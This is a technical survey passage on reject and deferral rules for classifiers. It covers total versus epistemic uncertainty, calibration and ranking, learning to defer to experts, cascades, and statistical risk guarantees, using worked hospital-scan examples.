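Total uncertainty depends on the loss, and the versions for different losses can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose a model gives three possible diagnoses the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) for one patient and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for another. For the Brier loss in the table, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, coded as 1 for the true label and 0 for the others, total uncertainty is 1 − Σ p̄².

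| Predicted probabilities | Error probability (0/1 loss) | Brier total | Entropy (log loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.37 bits |

Entropy is higher for the second patient because three diagnoses are still possible instead of two. But the predictor is less likely to be wrong about that patient, with an error probability of 0.4 compared with 0.5 for the first. If it may answer for only one of them and chooses the one with lower entropy, it will answer for the first patient. Choosing by the Brier total leads to the same mistake.

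Both measures are valid, but for different losses. If the clinic wanted the probabilities themselves and scored them by log loss, the second patient's forecast would have the higher expected loss, and the clinic should withhold that one. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* derives variance from squared loss and entropy from log loss in this way.

With two classes, all three totals fall as the higher probability rises, so they rank inputs in the same order. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) note this in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, and expect little difference on many-class datasets too when the model spreads most of its probability over only a few classes. Even with two classes, the choice of total matters when it is compared with a fixed rejection cost. A top probability of 0.8 gives an error probability of 0.2 and an entropy of 0.72 bits, but only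 the error probability can be compared with a cost measured in errors.

### The premises

The rule is optimal if the model and prior are sound, abstaining has a fixed cost, each decision is independent of the others, and nobody learns from the deferred cases.

"Optimal" here means the lowest average loss over all the truths that the prior allows. The loss under the actual truth may be quite different. On input 2, if the second network is right, "malignant" is wrong 60% of the time rather than 30%. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that, given the learner's beliefs, total uncertainty is the estimate of the learner's true expected loss with the lowest expected squared error. There is no general guarantee that this estimate is accurate.

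A flaw that all the candidates share is worse, because it can't be detected from their outputs. If every network in an ensemble gives 0.95 for "malignant" and the true probability is 0.6, then T is 0.05 and E is 0, but the prediction is wrong with probability 0.4. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) accounts for this gap by adding a bias term to the aleatoric and epistemic ones, in a decomposition that scores the true distribution against the model's beliefs. A model can compute the other two terms from its own outputs, but the bias term requires the true distribution.

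The prior is a weak point for neural networks. In their 2024 paper, Hofman and colleagues concede that it is hard to specify a meaningful prior over such a complex space of models. A uniform prior over models, meant to express ignorance, generally implies definite beliefs about the labels. The paper describes an alternative, the "Levi agent", named after the decision theorist Isaac Levi, which keeps a set of plausible distributions without weighting them.

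Such an agent cannot average, so it needs another criterion, and Simeone pairs sets of this kind with a worst-case rule. This rule separates the two inputs in the ensemble example. If abstaining has a loss of 0.35, the worst-case expected loss of answering "malignant" is 0.3 on input 1, so the agent should answer, and 0.6 on input 2, so it should reject. Disagreement between networks is therefore irrelevant only if the agent is willing to weight them.

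Being cautious only about outcomes does not have this effect. Simeone also considers an agent that maximizes the result it can guarantee with probability 1 − α. Under 0/1 loss, with an abstention penalty between 0 and 1, this agent should answer exactly when T is at most α. The threshold no longer depends on the penalty, but it still applies to total uncertainty.

A fixed loss for abstaining is a strong assumption when abstaining means deferring to a person or a larger model. Simeone notes that one can instead use the loss from the decision that the person or larger model finally makes.

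The assumption of a single decision matters because candidates make correlated errors. Suppose a hospital answers 100 scans of one type at once. If the scans are like input 1, the hospital should expect around 30 errors. If they are like input 2, the same network is right about all of them, so the hospital will have either no errors or around 60. The expected number is 30 in both cases, so the rule treats the two batches alike. This is optimal if the total loss is the sum of the losses on each scan, but not if 60 errors at once do more than twice the harm of 30.

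*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same point with a fair coin and a coin that always lands on one unknown side. One toss is 50–50 for either coin. Over two tosses, the fair coin can give any of four results, but the other can give only two heads or two tails. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proves that accurate predictions of single labels are not enough for several kinds of combined and sequential decisions, which need joint probabilities for many labels.

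If the predictor can learn from deferred cases, the two inputs are no longer equivalent, even when the total loss is the sum of the losses on individual cases. Suppose abstaining has a loss of 0.35, the radiologist's diagnosis becomes a new training label, and one more scan of the same type will follow. If the predictor answers input 2 now, it learns nothing, and its expected loss is 0.3 on each scan.

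If the predictor defers, the diagnosis is "malignant" with probability 0.7. This raises the first network's posterior probability to 0.71 and lowers T on the next scan to 0.17. With probability 0.3 the diagnosis is "benign", which rules out the first network and raises T to 0.4, so the predictor should defer again, with a loss of 0.35. The expected loss on the next scan is 0.7 × 0.171 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.225. Deferring therefore adds 0.05 to the loss now and lowers the expected loss on the next scan by 0.075. On input 1 the diagnosis cannot change either network's weight, so deferring adds 0.05 to the loss without lowering it later.

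Paplhám and colleagues show that the best single case to label is the one whose label most reduces the retrained model's expected error over all future inputs. Epistemic uncertainty at the current input is not the right score for choosing that case either, because a scan can have high epistemic uncertainty and still be a poor choice if the hospital will rarely see another like it.

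## Why calibrated confidence can still give a poor reject rule

A calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the scans on which it has a confidence of 0.8, on 90% of those at 0.9, and so on. Chow's proof needs a stronger property because it uses r(x), the conditional risk at each input. Calibration fixes only the average of r(x) over inputs that share a confidence, and those inputs can have very different risks.

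### Sharp and blurred scans

Suppose half of a hospital's scans are sharp and half are blurred. The classifier is right on 95% of the sharp scans and 55% of the blurred ones, but it assigns a confidence of 0.75 to every scan. It is right on 75% of scans overall, so it is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a model predicts an expected loss of 0.25 for every scan. This is correct on average, but the expected loss is 0.45 for the half of the scans that are blurred and 0.05 for the rest. If abstaining has a loss of 0.3, a threshold on total uncertainty accepts every scan, because 0.25 is below 0.3, and the average loss is 0.25. Rejecting the blurred scans would reduce the average loss to 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.175.

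No rule that depends only on the confidence s can do better than accepting every scan. Chow's proof still holds with s in place of the input x. Because the confidence is calibrated, answering at confidence s has an expected loss of 1 − s, so the best rule based only on s abstains when 1 − s exceeds the loss from abstaining. A rule that also uses the scan's sharpness is outside this class and does better here.

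A calibrated score can also rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose a classifier assigns confidence 0.8 to some scans and 0.7 to others. In the 0.8 group, it is right on 99% of one half and 61% of the other, which averages to 80%. In the 0.7 group, every scan has a 70% chance of a correct prediction. Both levels are calibrated, but with a rejection cost of 0.25, the rule accepts scans with a conditional risk of 0.39 and rejects scans with a risk of 0.30.

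### What recalibration changes

Recalibration uses held-out labelled data to make a classifier's confidences more accurate. Suppose a network is right on only 75% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.9. If an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.2, the reject rule abstains when confidence is below 0.8. It therefore answers these inputs, with an average loss of 0.25. Recalibration lowers their confidence to 0.75, so the rule abstains and the loss falls to 0.2.

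Recalibration helps a user who sets the threshold from a stated cost. But Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that it doesn't help a user with a target coverage if it keeps the confidences in the same order, because the risk-coverage curve then stays the same.

Some corrections do change the ranking, and can make it worse. Histogram binning gives every confidence within an interval the same new value, which removes the order inside the interval. Vector scaling adjusts the network's output for each class separately and can reorder inputs freely. Rabanser and Papernot advise against both methods for selective classification, citing experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues in which both made the ranking worse. However, the version of the work in Rabanser's thesis lists vector scaling and a form of binning among the ways to improve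 the ranking.

Temperature scaling, the most common method, is a borderline case. A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T, so the highest probability becomes

1 / (1 + Σ exp((z_j − z_max)/T)),

where the sum is over the classes other than the top one. With two classes, the sum has one term and the ranking cannot change. With three or more it can, as an example from Rabanser and Papernot illustrates.

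| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, −3, −3) | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| (0, −0.1, −3) | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The input with two equal runners-up has the higher confidence at T = 1 and the lower confidence at T = 3. The inputs stay swapped after the temperature at which their confidences cross, so Rabanser and Papernot cannot conclude that such swaps are very rare from the fact that the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. How often swaps happen has to be measured. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, fitted a temperature to each of 523 image classifiers on 5,000 images and tested it on 45,000 others. The classifiers whose ranking improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, and better ranking did not reliably come with better calibration.

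### The gap to a perfect ordering

To measure ranking separately from calibration, Rabanser and Papernot compare a selective classifier with an ordering that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If the classifier is right on 75% of inputs, this ordering makes no errors up to 75% coverage. The gap at a given coverage is the difference between the two accuracies on accepted inputs. The average gap over all coverages equals the AURC minus the lowest AURC possible with the same number of errors. For the table of ten scans at the start, the average gap is 0.128 − 0.065 = 0.063.

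They attribute the gap to five sources:

- Label noise is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs.
- Model limits are meant to capture how far the classifier falls short of the best one on those inputs.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It compares the accepted inputs with an equal number that have the lowest true conditional risk.
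- Sampling noise is the chance variation in a finite test set.
- Optimisation and shift cover imperfect training and differences between the training and test data.

Their main theorem bounds the gap, with unlimited test data, by the sum of label noise, model limits and ranking error. The theorem is false as stated. Suppose that every scan has a 0.25 probability of malignancy and the classifier always predicts "malignant". At 25% coverage, the perfect ordering has an accuracy of 1 and the classifier has an accuracy of 0.25, so the gap is 0.75. Label noise is 0.25. Ranking error is zero because all the scans are equally risky. Model limits are also zero, because their formula compares the classifier's probability of being right with the probability of malignancy, and the two are equal whenever the classifier predicts "malignant". The bound is therefore 0.25, which is smaller than the gap.

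The proof fails because the term meant to cover model limits always averages to zero. Redefining model limits as the excess error over the best classifier repairs the inequality but makes it nearly trivial, because label noise and model limits then add up to the selective risk, which the gap can never exceed.

The accuracy gap between a reject rule and the perfect ordering splits exactly into two parts, the ranking error and the gap that would remain if the rule ranked inputs by their true conditional risk. For the sharp and blurred scans at 50% coverage, the perfect ordering has an accuracy of 1, accepting only the sharp scans gives 0.95, and a rule based on the calibrated confidence gives 0.75 because it can only accept scans at random. Ranking error therefore accounts for 0.20 of the 0.25 gap, even though the classifier has no calibration error. The other 0.05 would remain under any reject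 rule that uses only the scan, unless the classifier itself changed.

### Better calibration with the same ranking

The experiments do not depend on the theorem. Rabanser and Papernot used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and three networks of increasing size, namely a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50. They compared softmax response with three alternatives. Temperature scaling corrects the outputs of the trained network. Self-adaptive training revises uncertain labels during training and adds an "abstain" class. The deep ensemble averages five networks. The table gives the average gap, then the calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence. Lower is better for both. The figures are from Rabanser's thesis.

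| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the gap. The ensemble was less well calibrated than the temperature-scaled network, yet its gap was 24% smaller. Temperature scaling changed the calibration error much less on the two larger networks, so those results are a weaker test of whether better calibration narrows the gap.

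Softmax response and temperature scaling use the same predictions, so accuracy can't explain a difference between their gaps. Self-adaptive training and ensembles also change the predictions, and more accurate classifiers tend to have smaller gaps, so some of the improvement from these two methods may come from accuracy rather than ranking. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 reduced the gap by more than half, which was a larger effect than any of the scores had. The gap widened under distribution shift.

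### Predicting the classifier's loss

A hospital that suspected a hidden group, such as the blurred scans, could train a second model to predict the classifier's loss on each scan. If the second model is more accurate than the classifier's own estimate, that estimate has missed something. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) identify what it has missed in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*. Their baseline is the loss a classifier expects if its own probabilities are correct, which is the same as total uncertainty. They define the second model's advantage as how much it reduces mean squared error compared with this baseline.

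Let p be the predicted probability of malignancy and let y be 1 for a malignant tumour and 0 for a benign one. Under squared loss the classifier loses (y − p)² and expects to lose p(1 − p). The difference is

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p).

The left side is the error in the estimated loss, and the right side is the error in the probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on p. So if a model can predict the left side from the scan, p is systematically too high or too low on some scans.

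The property that rules this out is multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping subgroups at once. Formally, one chooses a set of weight functions w with values between −1 and 1, which may depend on the input and on p. The multicalibration error M is the largest absolute value of the average of (y − p)w over that set. Gollakota and colleagues proved that

A/2 ≤ M ≤ √A′,

where A is the largest advantage of any loss predictor in a given class, A′ is the same for a slightly larger class, and the weight functions are built from the loss predictors. So a second model can beat total uncertainty only if the classifier is miscalibrated on some subgroup, and a large enough failure of that kind always lets some model beat it.

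Suppose the classifier in the earlier example gives every scan a 0.75 probability of malignancy, when 95% of the sharp scans and 55% of the blurred ones are malignant. Its probabilities imply an expected squared loss of 0.1875 on every scan, but the actual average is 0.0875 on sharp scans and 0.2875 on blurred ones. A second model could learn this difference from the images. Changing the probabilities to 0.95 for sharp scans and 0.55 for blurred ones fixes the problem. Every scan keeps the label "malignant", but a threshold on total uncertainty now rejects the blurred scans and achieves the lower average loss of 0.175.

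The second model can detect only ordinary miscalibration from the confidence alone, but with the scan it can detect subgroups that are visible in the image. Gollakota and colleagues also describe a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere but has its own doctors' observations and patients' histories. Such a model can be multicalibrated on everything in the X-ray and still fail on groups that can be identified only from patients' histories.

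Under squared loss, a classifier can also estimate its loss exactly when its probabilities are wrong. If it predicts p = 0.5, the loss is 0.25 whatever the label, so its estimate is correct even if every tumour given that prediction is malignant. This cannot happen under 0/1 loss, where the loss always depends on the label.

Gollakota and colleagues trained four kinds of loss predictor for six kinds of classifier on two tabular datasets, one on credit default and one on bank marketing. The loss predictors' advantage grew with the highest calibration error in any of 13 or 15 predefined subgroups. But it was substantial mainly for the classifiers that were poorly calibrated overall, which were decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes. Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks were well calibrated overall, and loss predictors had almost no advantage on them, even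 within subgroups. On these data, ordinary calibration was a good sign that no large hidden group existed.

Rabanser and Papernot go further and claim that the ranking error is at most √(2A) at every coverage. This is also false. Suppose that a classifier is always right on 1% of inputs, is right on 75% of the rest, and has the same calibrated confidence of 0.7525 on all of them. Under 0/1 loss, the best possible loss predictor has an advantage A of about 0.0006, which gives a bound of 0.035, but the ranking error at 1% coverage is 0.2475. The proof omits a division by coverage. Restoring it gives a bound of √(2A/c) at coverage c, which holds for the best possible loss predictor. A small advantage therefore rules out a large ranking error at high coverage but not at very low coverage, where the classifier may be failing to identify a small group of safe inputs.

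A second model's large advantage in predicting a network's losses also doesn't prove that the network's confidence ranks inputs poorly. If the confidence is ten percentage points too high on every input, the second model will easily beat the network's own loss estimates, although the ranking may be perfect. This makes another of Rabanser and Papernot's experiments harder to interpret. In it, a small network predicted a ResNet-18's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, the small network's advantage grew during training for softmax response and temperature scaling but stayed near its starting level for self-adaptive training and ensembles. The growth could reflect worse ranking, increasing overconfidence or both.

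### A threshold for each class

We can always group a classifier's predictions by predicted label. Suppose that among patients with a confidence of 0.8, half are predicted "ill", which is right 70% of the time, and half are predicted "healthy", which is right 90% of the time. The confidence is calibrated on average. If abstaining has a loss of 0.25, the rule should reject the "ill" predictions and accept the "healthy" ones. A single threshold can't separate them because they have the same confidence, but a threshold of 0.85 for "ill" and 0.75 for "healthy" can.

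*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) proposes replacing Chow's single reject threshold with one for each class when the posteriors are only estimates. In its example, two classes have bell-shaped distributions, and where they overlap, the estimated posteriors are too high for one class and too low for the other. No single threshold on these estimates recovers the optimal reject region, but a higher threshold for the overestimated class and a lower one for the other recover it exactly.

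For any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's rule, because setting all the thresholds equal gives Chow's rule. Whether the extra thresholds help in practice depends on the errors in the probability estimates and on having enough labelled data to set the thresholds.

Fumera and colleagues tested separate thresholds for each class on 10,944 pixels from remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell in England, with five classes including potatoes, carrots and bare soil. They started with thresholds low enough to accept every pixel, then repeatedly raised whichever one gained the most accuracy per additional rejection. For both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network, class thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at rejection rates of up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to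 measure accuracy. Five adjustable thresholds can fit chance patterns in a test set more closely than one can, so the improvement on new pixels may be smaller.

Class thresholds correct only errors that vary with the predicted label. They would not help with the sharp and blurred scans, which all have the label "malignant" and the same confidence.

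## Deferral problems in which one threshold on total uncertainty is not optimal

A single threshold failed on the sharp and blurred scans because the model's probabilities did not reflect the difference between them. It can also fail when the probabilities are exact. Chow's proof assumes that every rejection has the same loss, that the aim is a low average loss, and that the decision on one case does not affect later ones. Dropping any of these assumptions changes the best rule.

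### When the receiver also makes mistakes

A deferred scan goes to a radiologist, who is sometimes wrong. Let m(x) be the probability that the model labels input x correctly and q(x) the probability that the receiver does. Under 0/1 loss, answering has an expected loss of 1 − m(x). Deferring has an expected loss of 1 − q(x) + c, where c now covers only the receiver's time. Deferring is therefore better when

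q(x) − m(x) > c.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues proved this rule for cascades, in which a small model passes some inputs to a larger one (*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, 2023). Mozannar and Sontag had already derived the version with c = 0 for deferral to human experts, which researchers call learning to defer (*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, 2020). Soen, Thobaben and colleagues explain that, for other losses, the model should defer when its expected loss exceeds the receiver's by at least c (*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, 2026).

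Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.6 on two kinds of scan, and c is 0.1. The radiologist is right on 55% of the first kind and 95% of the second.

| | Receiver right 55% of the time | Receiver right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from answering | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Expected loss from deferring | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Best decision | answer | defer |

A threshold on total uncertainty leads to the same decision for both kinds of scan. If the two kinds are equally common, answering every scan gives an average loss of 0.40, and deferring every scan gives 0.35. Deferring only the second kind lowers the average loss to 0.275.

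Total uncertainty is still the expected loss from answering, but the optimal rule now defers when it exceeds c plus the receiver's error rate on that input. If the radiologist errs on 5% of scans of every kind, one threshold at 0.15 is optimal, as in Chow's rule with a larger c.

A confidence threshold can be optimal even when the receiver's accuracy varies. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that it is optimal at every deferral rate if ranking inputs by the model's accuracy, m, gives the same order as ranking them by m − q, where q is the receiver's accuracy. The threshold therefore stays optimal when a radiologist does worse on scans that are hard for the model, as long as the radiologist's accuracy falls more slowly than the model's. If m falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while q falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the gain from deferring rises from 0.05 to 0.25, so the least confident cases are still the ones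 to defer.

The condition fails when the receiver is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network on all the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a larger second network on all the dog images and a varying share of the others. When the second network was trained on all the other images, comparing the two networks' confidences did little better than a threshold on the first network's confidence. When it was trained on only 4% or 2% of them, the threshold sent it many images that it was bad at classifying, and comparing confidences gave clearly higher accuracy.

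However, comparing confidences means running the large network on every image, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a third, very small network that uses the first network's output to predict the gain from deferring. Its training target was 1 if only the second network was right, −1 if only the first was right, and 0 otherwise. The average of this target at a given input is q − m. The learned rule beat the confidence threshold, especially when the cascade deferred few images. But it overfit badly when the specialist had seen 8% of the non-dog images and its errors were harder to predict. If the first network's output doesn't help predict where the second will fail, the best estimate of q is a constant, and the learned rule reduces to a confidence threshold.

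### Learning how good the expert is

A human expert may have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history, so q(x) can be high even when the scan is ambiguous. It has to be estimated from the expert's past decisions. Mozannar and Sontag do this by adding "defer" to the classifier as an extra class. Their training loss falls as the network gives more probability to the true label and, whenever the expert was right, to "defer" as well. The network that minimizes the expected loss outputs p(y|x)/(1 + q(x)) for each label and q(x)/(1 + q(x)) for "defer". The "defer" output is the largest exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model.

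This gives the correct decision when c is 0, but a user with a deferral cost needs q itself. In theory, a "defer" output of 0.47 means the expert is right about 90% of the time, because 0.47/(1 − 0.47) is about 0.9. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) points out that nothing keeps a trained network's output within the valid range, and an output of 0.6 would imply a probability of 1.5.

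The expert's strengths also affect which classifier is best. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases that a linear classifier cannot fit at once, and an expert who is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained without the deferral rule compromises between the groups and may do badly on both. Training the classifier and the rule together allows the classifier to fit the smaller group while the rule defers the larger one to the expert.

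*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, with several experts and no deferral fees, the model should compare itself with the expert most likely to be right on that input. An expert's accuracy can also change over time, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) derives the same comparison using the expert's current accuracy. If a radiologist is right 95% of the time in the morning and 65% late at night, a model with a confidence of 0.7 and a deferral fee of 0.1 should defer in the morning and answer at night, even though its uncertainty is the same at both times.

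A deferral rule uses either the model's answer or the expert's, so even the best rule can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example with four equally likely labels, in which the model's data narrow the answer to two labels and the expert's information settles which of the two is right. If the expert decides without the model's data and also has two labels left, the model and the expert are each right half the time, and so is any rule for choosing between them. The model would be right every time if it also had the expert's information.

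### When the aim is low regret

A confidence threshold also wastes deferrals when labels are noisy. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random training labels to the images in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Neither network could learn these classes, so deferring their images to the second network added computation without improving accuracy. A confidence threshold still tended to defer them because the first network's confidence was low.

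The same problem arises with any receiver that has only the model's input. Let A be the error rate of the best possible predictor at x, and let E be the model's regret, which is its error rate minus A. A receiver with the same input has an error rate of at least A, so deferring reduces the error rate by at most E. If the receiver is the best possible predictor, the reduction is exactly E, and deferring is worthwhile when E exceeds c. The aleatoric part, A, cancels because it is in both error rates.

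Franc and Paplham reached this rule by changing the loss. In their objective, the loss for answering is the regret, which is the prediction's loss minus that of the best predictor for the true parameters, and the loss for rejecting is a fixed amount δ. The optimal prediction stays the same because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the prediction. For a Bayesian learner, the expected regret given the data is the epistemic uncertainty E(x, D), so by the input-by-input argument from Chow's proof, the optimal rule is to answer if E(x, D) is at most δ and reject otherwise.

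In the straight-line example, the total-uncertainty rule with a rejection cost of 2 abstains at x = 0 because of the noise. With ten training points and a prior variance of 1 for the intercept, uncertainty about the line adds only about 0.2 there, so the epistemic rule with δ = 1 answers. At x = −8, where the line itself is uncertain, both rules abstain.

Franc and Paplham also simulated a harder version with cubic curves. The epistemic rule had the lowest regret at every training set size, although the total-uncertainty rule was almost as good when there were few training points. This confirms the derivation but gives no reason to want low regret, because they scored the rules by regret, which the epistemic rule minimizes.

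A threshold on regret might suit a device with a small model and a connection to a much better one. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) mentions a smart speaker that can send hard requests to a server. If a recording is so noisy that the server's model could only guess too, sending it wastes battery power and time. The server's model isn't perfect, so the regret overstates the gain from sending a request, and a threshold on the true regret would send too many requests.

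The case for answering when regret is low is much weaker if abstaining avoids the loss or brings in new information. Suppose a scan is known to leave a 60% chance of one diagnosis and a 40% chance of another. A model that picks the likelier diagnosis has no regret, so it answers under the epistemic rule, and the patient has a 40% chance of a wrong diagnosis. No one could have done better from the scan, but that doesn't help the patient, particularly if a biopsy would have settled the question. The rule is also harder to check, because regret can't be measured from ordinary datasets.

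### Limits on both risk and regret

A user may want to limit both quantities. Paplhám and colleagues consider a predictor that should answer as many inputs as possible while its average loss on them stays below r and its average regret below γ. They proved that the optimal rule answers when

(1 − λ)A(x) + λE(x) ≤ τ,

for some λ between 1/2 and 1 and some threshold τ. Here A and E are the true values, not a model's estimates.

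The range of λ follows from a short calculation. Give the limit on loss a price u and the limit on regret a price v, neither of them negative. The price measures how much coverage the predictor would gain if that limit were slightly looser, and it is zero for a limit that has no effect. The best rule answers when u(A + E) + vE is below a constant. This expression equals uA + (u + v)E, and dividing by the sum of the two weights gives

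λ = (u + v)/(2u + v).

If only the limit on loss matters, v is zero, λ is 1/2, and the rule is a threshold on total uncertainty. If only the limit on regret matters, λ is 1 and the rule is a threshold on epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic part counts towards both limits and the aleatoric part only towards the limit on loss, so λ is never below 1/2 and no pair of such limits could justify a threshold on aleatoric uncertainty alone.

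Suppose a model predicts tumour diameters from two scans under squared loss. The first scan is noisy, with A = 4 and E = 0. The second is of an unfamiliar type, with A = 1 and E = 2.

| λ | Score of the noisy scan | Score of the unfamiliar scan | Rejected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | noisy scan |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | tie |
| 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | unfamiliar scan |

The hospital would choose the limits r and γ rather than λ, which depends on them and on the mix of scans. Adding a limit on loss also partly addresses the objection about noisy cases, because it restricts how many of them the predictor can answer before its average loss reaches r.

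The theorem assumes that the score varies continuously across inputs. This assumption may fail under 0/1 loss, because the regret is exactly zero wherever the model picks the best label. The rule may then have to choose at random among tied inputs.

Paplhám and colleagues also simulated a regression problem in which they knew every quantity and had each rule reject a fifth of the inputs. The total and epistemic rules agreed on only 26% of the inputs that at least one of them rejected. On most of the real datasets they tested, however, loss and regret ranked the inputs similarly.

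### When deferred cases return with labels

The third assumption fails when the model can learn from the receiver's answers. Suppose there are two types of scan. Scans of the first type are each malignant with a known probability of 0.6, independently of the others. Scans of the second type all have the same label, and the model believes with probability 0.6 that this label is "malignant". Total uncertainty is 0.4 for both types. Deferring has a loss of 0.5 and reveals the true label, while answering reveals nothing. Under Chow's rule, the model answers for every scan because 0.4 is less than 0.5.

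The table gives the expected total loss over several scans of one type.

| Number of scans | Answer all, either type | Defer the first, coin | Defer the first, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.5 |

When a fixed rule determines the labels, one deferral gives the model the correct label for every later scan, and the improvement in its predictions makes up for the deferral penalty by the second one. Deferring never makes up for its penalty when a coin flip determines each label, because the model already has the correct probabilities and another label won't improve its next prediction.

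In general, the model should defer when T + V exceeds c, where V is the expected reduction in later losses from having the label. V is zero for the coin. For the fixed rule, V is 0.4 times the expected number of later scans, so if at most one more scan will follow, deferring is better when the chance of that scan is above 25%. Epistemic uncertainty is 0 for the coin and 0.4 for the fixed rule, so it distinguishes the two types, but it does not depend on the number of later scans.

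Only joint predictions separate the types. The probability that "malignant" is wrong twice in a row is 0.16 for the coin and 0.4 for the fixed rule. Joint predictions are also needed to tell apart the two coins of Osband and colleagues, one fair and one that always lands on the same unknown side. To get as many heads as possible from these coins, the best plan is to toss the second one first, then keep it if it lands heads and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails.

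These results depend on who gets feedback and when. If a biopsy followed every diagnosis, answering would also reveal the label. Answering the first scan of the fixed-rule type would then give a total expected loss of 0.4, however many scans followed, and deferring would never be worthwhile. Gangrade and colleagues note that earlier work by Cortes and colleagues assumed the reverse of their own setting, that labels arrive only when the predictor answers. In that case, the value of information favours answering.

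The label may also improve the deferral rule rather than the model. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a language model stays fixed, and expert reviews help estimate how often its answers are right. Each review also takes up a place in a queue of limited capacity. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) argues that while the deferral rule is being learned, asking an expert is more valuable the more candidate rules the answer can eliminate. The most useful expert to ask may therefore not be the most accurate one for that case.

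Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, studied how often a system must defer to an expert while it learns fixed rules. Each query is a point in space, each label covers one convex region, and only the expert knows the boundaries. Their most cautious method answers when a new query lies between queries to which the expert gave the same label, and otherwise asks, so it never makes a mistake. If the queries fall evenly along a line with two labels, a few dozen questions are enough for the first 10,000 queries. In d dimensions, the bound on the total loss grows as the d-th power of log T for T queries. This bound is of little use for text represented by hundreds of numbers, so they also developed a version that guesses more freely.

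When labels are noisy, abstaining can remain the right decision on some inputs however much data the learner has. Gangrade and colleagues start with N candidate selective classifiers, one of which makes no mistakes because it abstains wherever it would otherwise err. The learner discards any candidate that it catches in a mistake, but it sees labels only when it abstains. When the remaining candidates disagree, it therefore abstains at random with a small probability p and otherwise gives one of their answers. A bad candidate makes roughly 1/p mistakes before the learner catches it, so the learner makes at most about N/p mistakes in total, up to a logarithmic factor. Over T inputs, it abstains about pT more times than the best candidate. Gangrade and colleagues proved that no method can improve on the way this trade-off between mistakes and extra abstentions grows with T.

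## Statistical guarantees on the error rate of accepted predictions

A hospital can limit a classifier's errors without trusting its probabilities. It needs a score that ranks the scans and a set of labelled scans not used in training, called calibration data. It tries thresholds on the calibration data and keeps one with so few errors among the accepted scans that a true error rate above the target is very unlikely. The score can be total uncertainty, softmax response or even a random number. A poor score lowers coverage but does not invalidate the guarantee. The calibration data are used only to set the threshold and do not change the classifier's confidences.

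### The exact bound for one threshold

Suppose the hospital fixes a threshold before looking at the labels. The classifier accepts n calibration scans and gets k of them wrong. If the true selective risk is b, the probability of k or fewer errors is

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^{n−j}.

The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the selective risk is the value of b for which the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed equals δ, a small number that the hospital chooses. If the true risk were higher than b, so few errors would be even less likely. The bound therefore falls below the true risk with probability at most δ.

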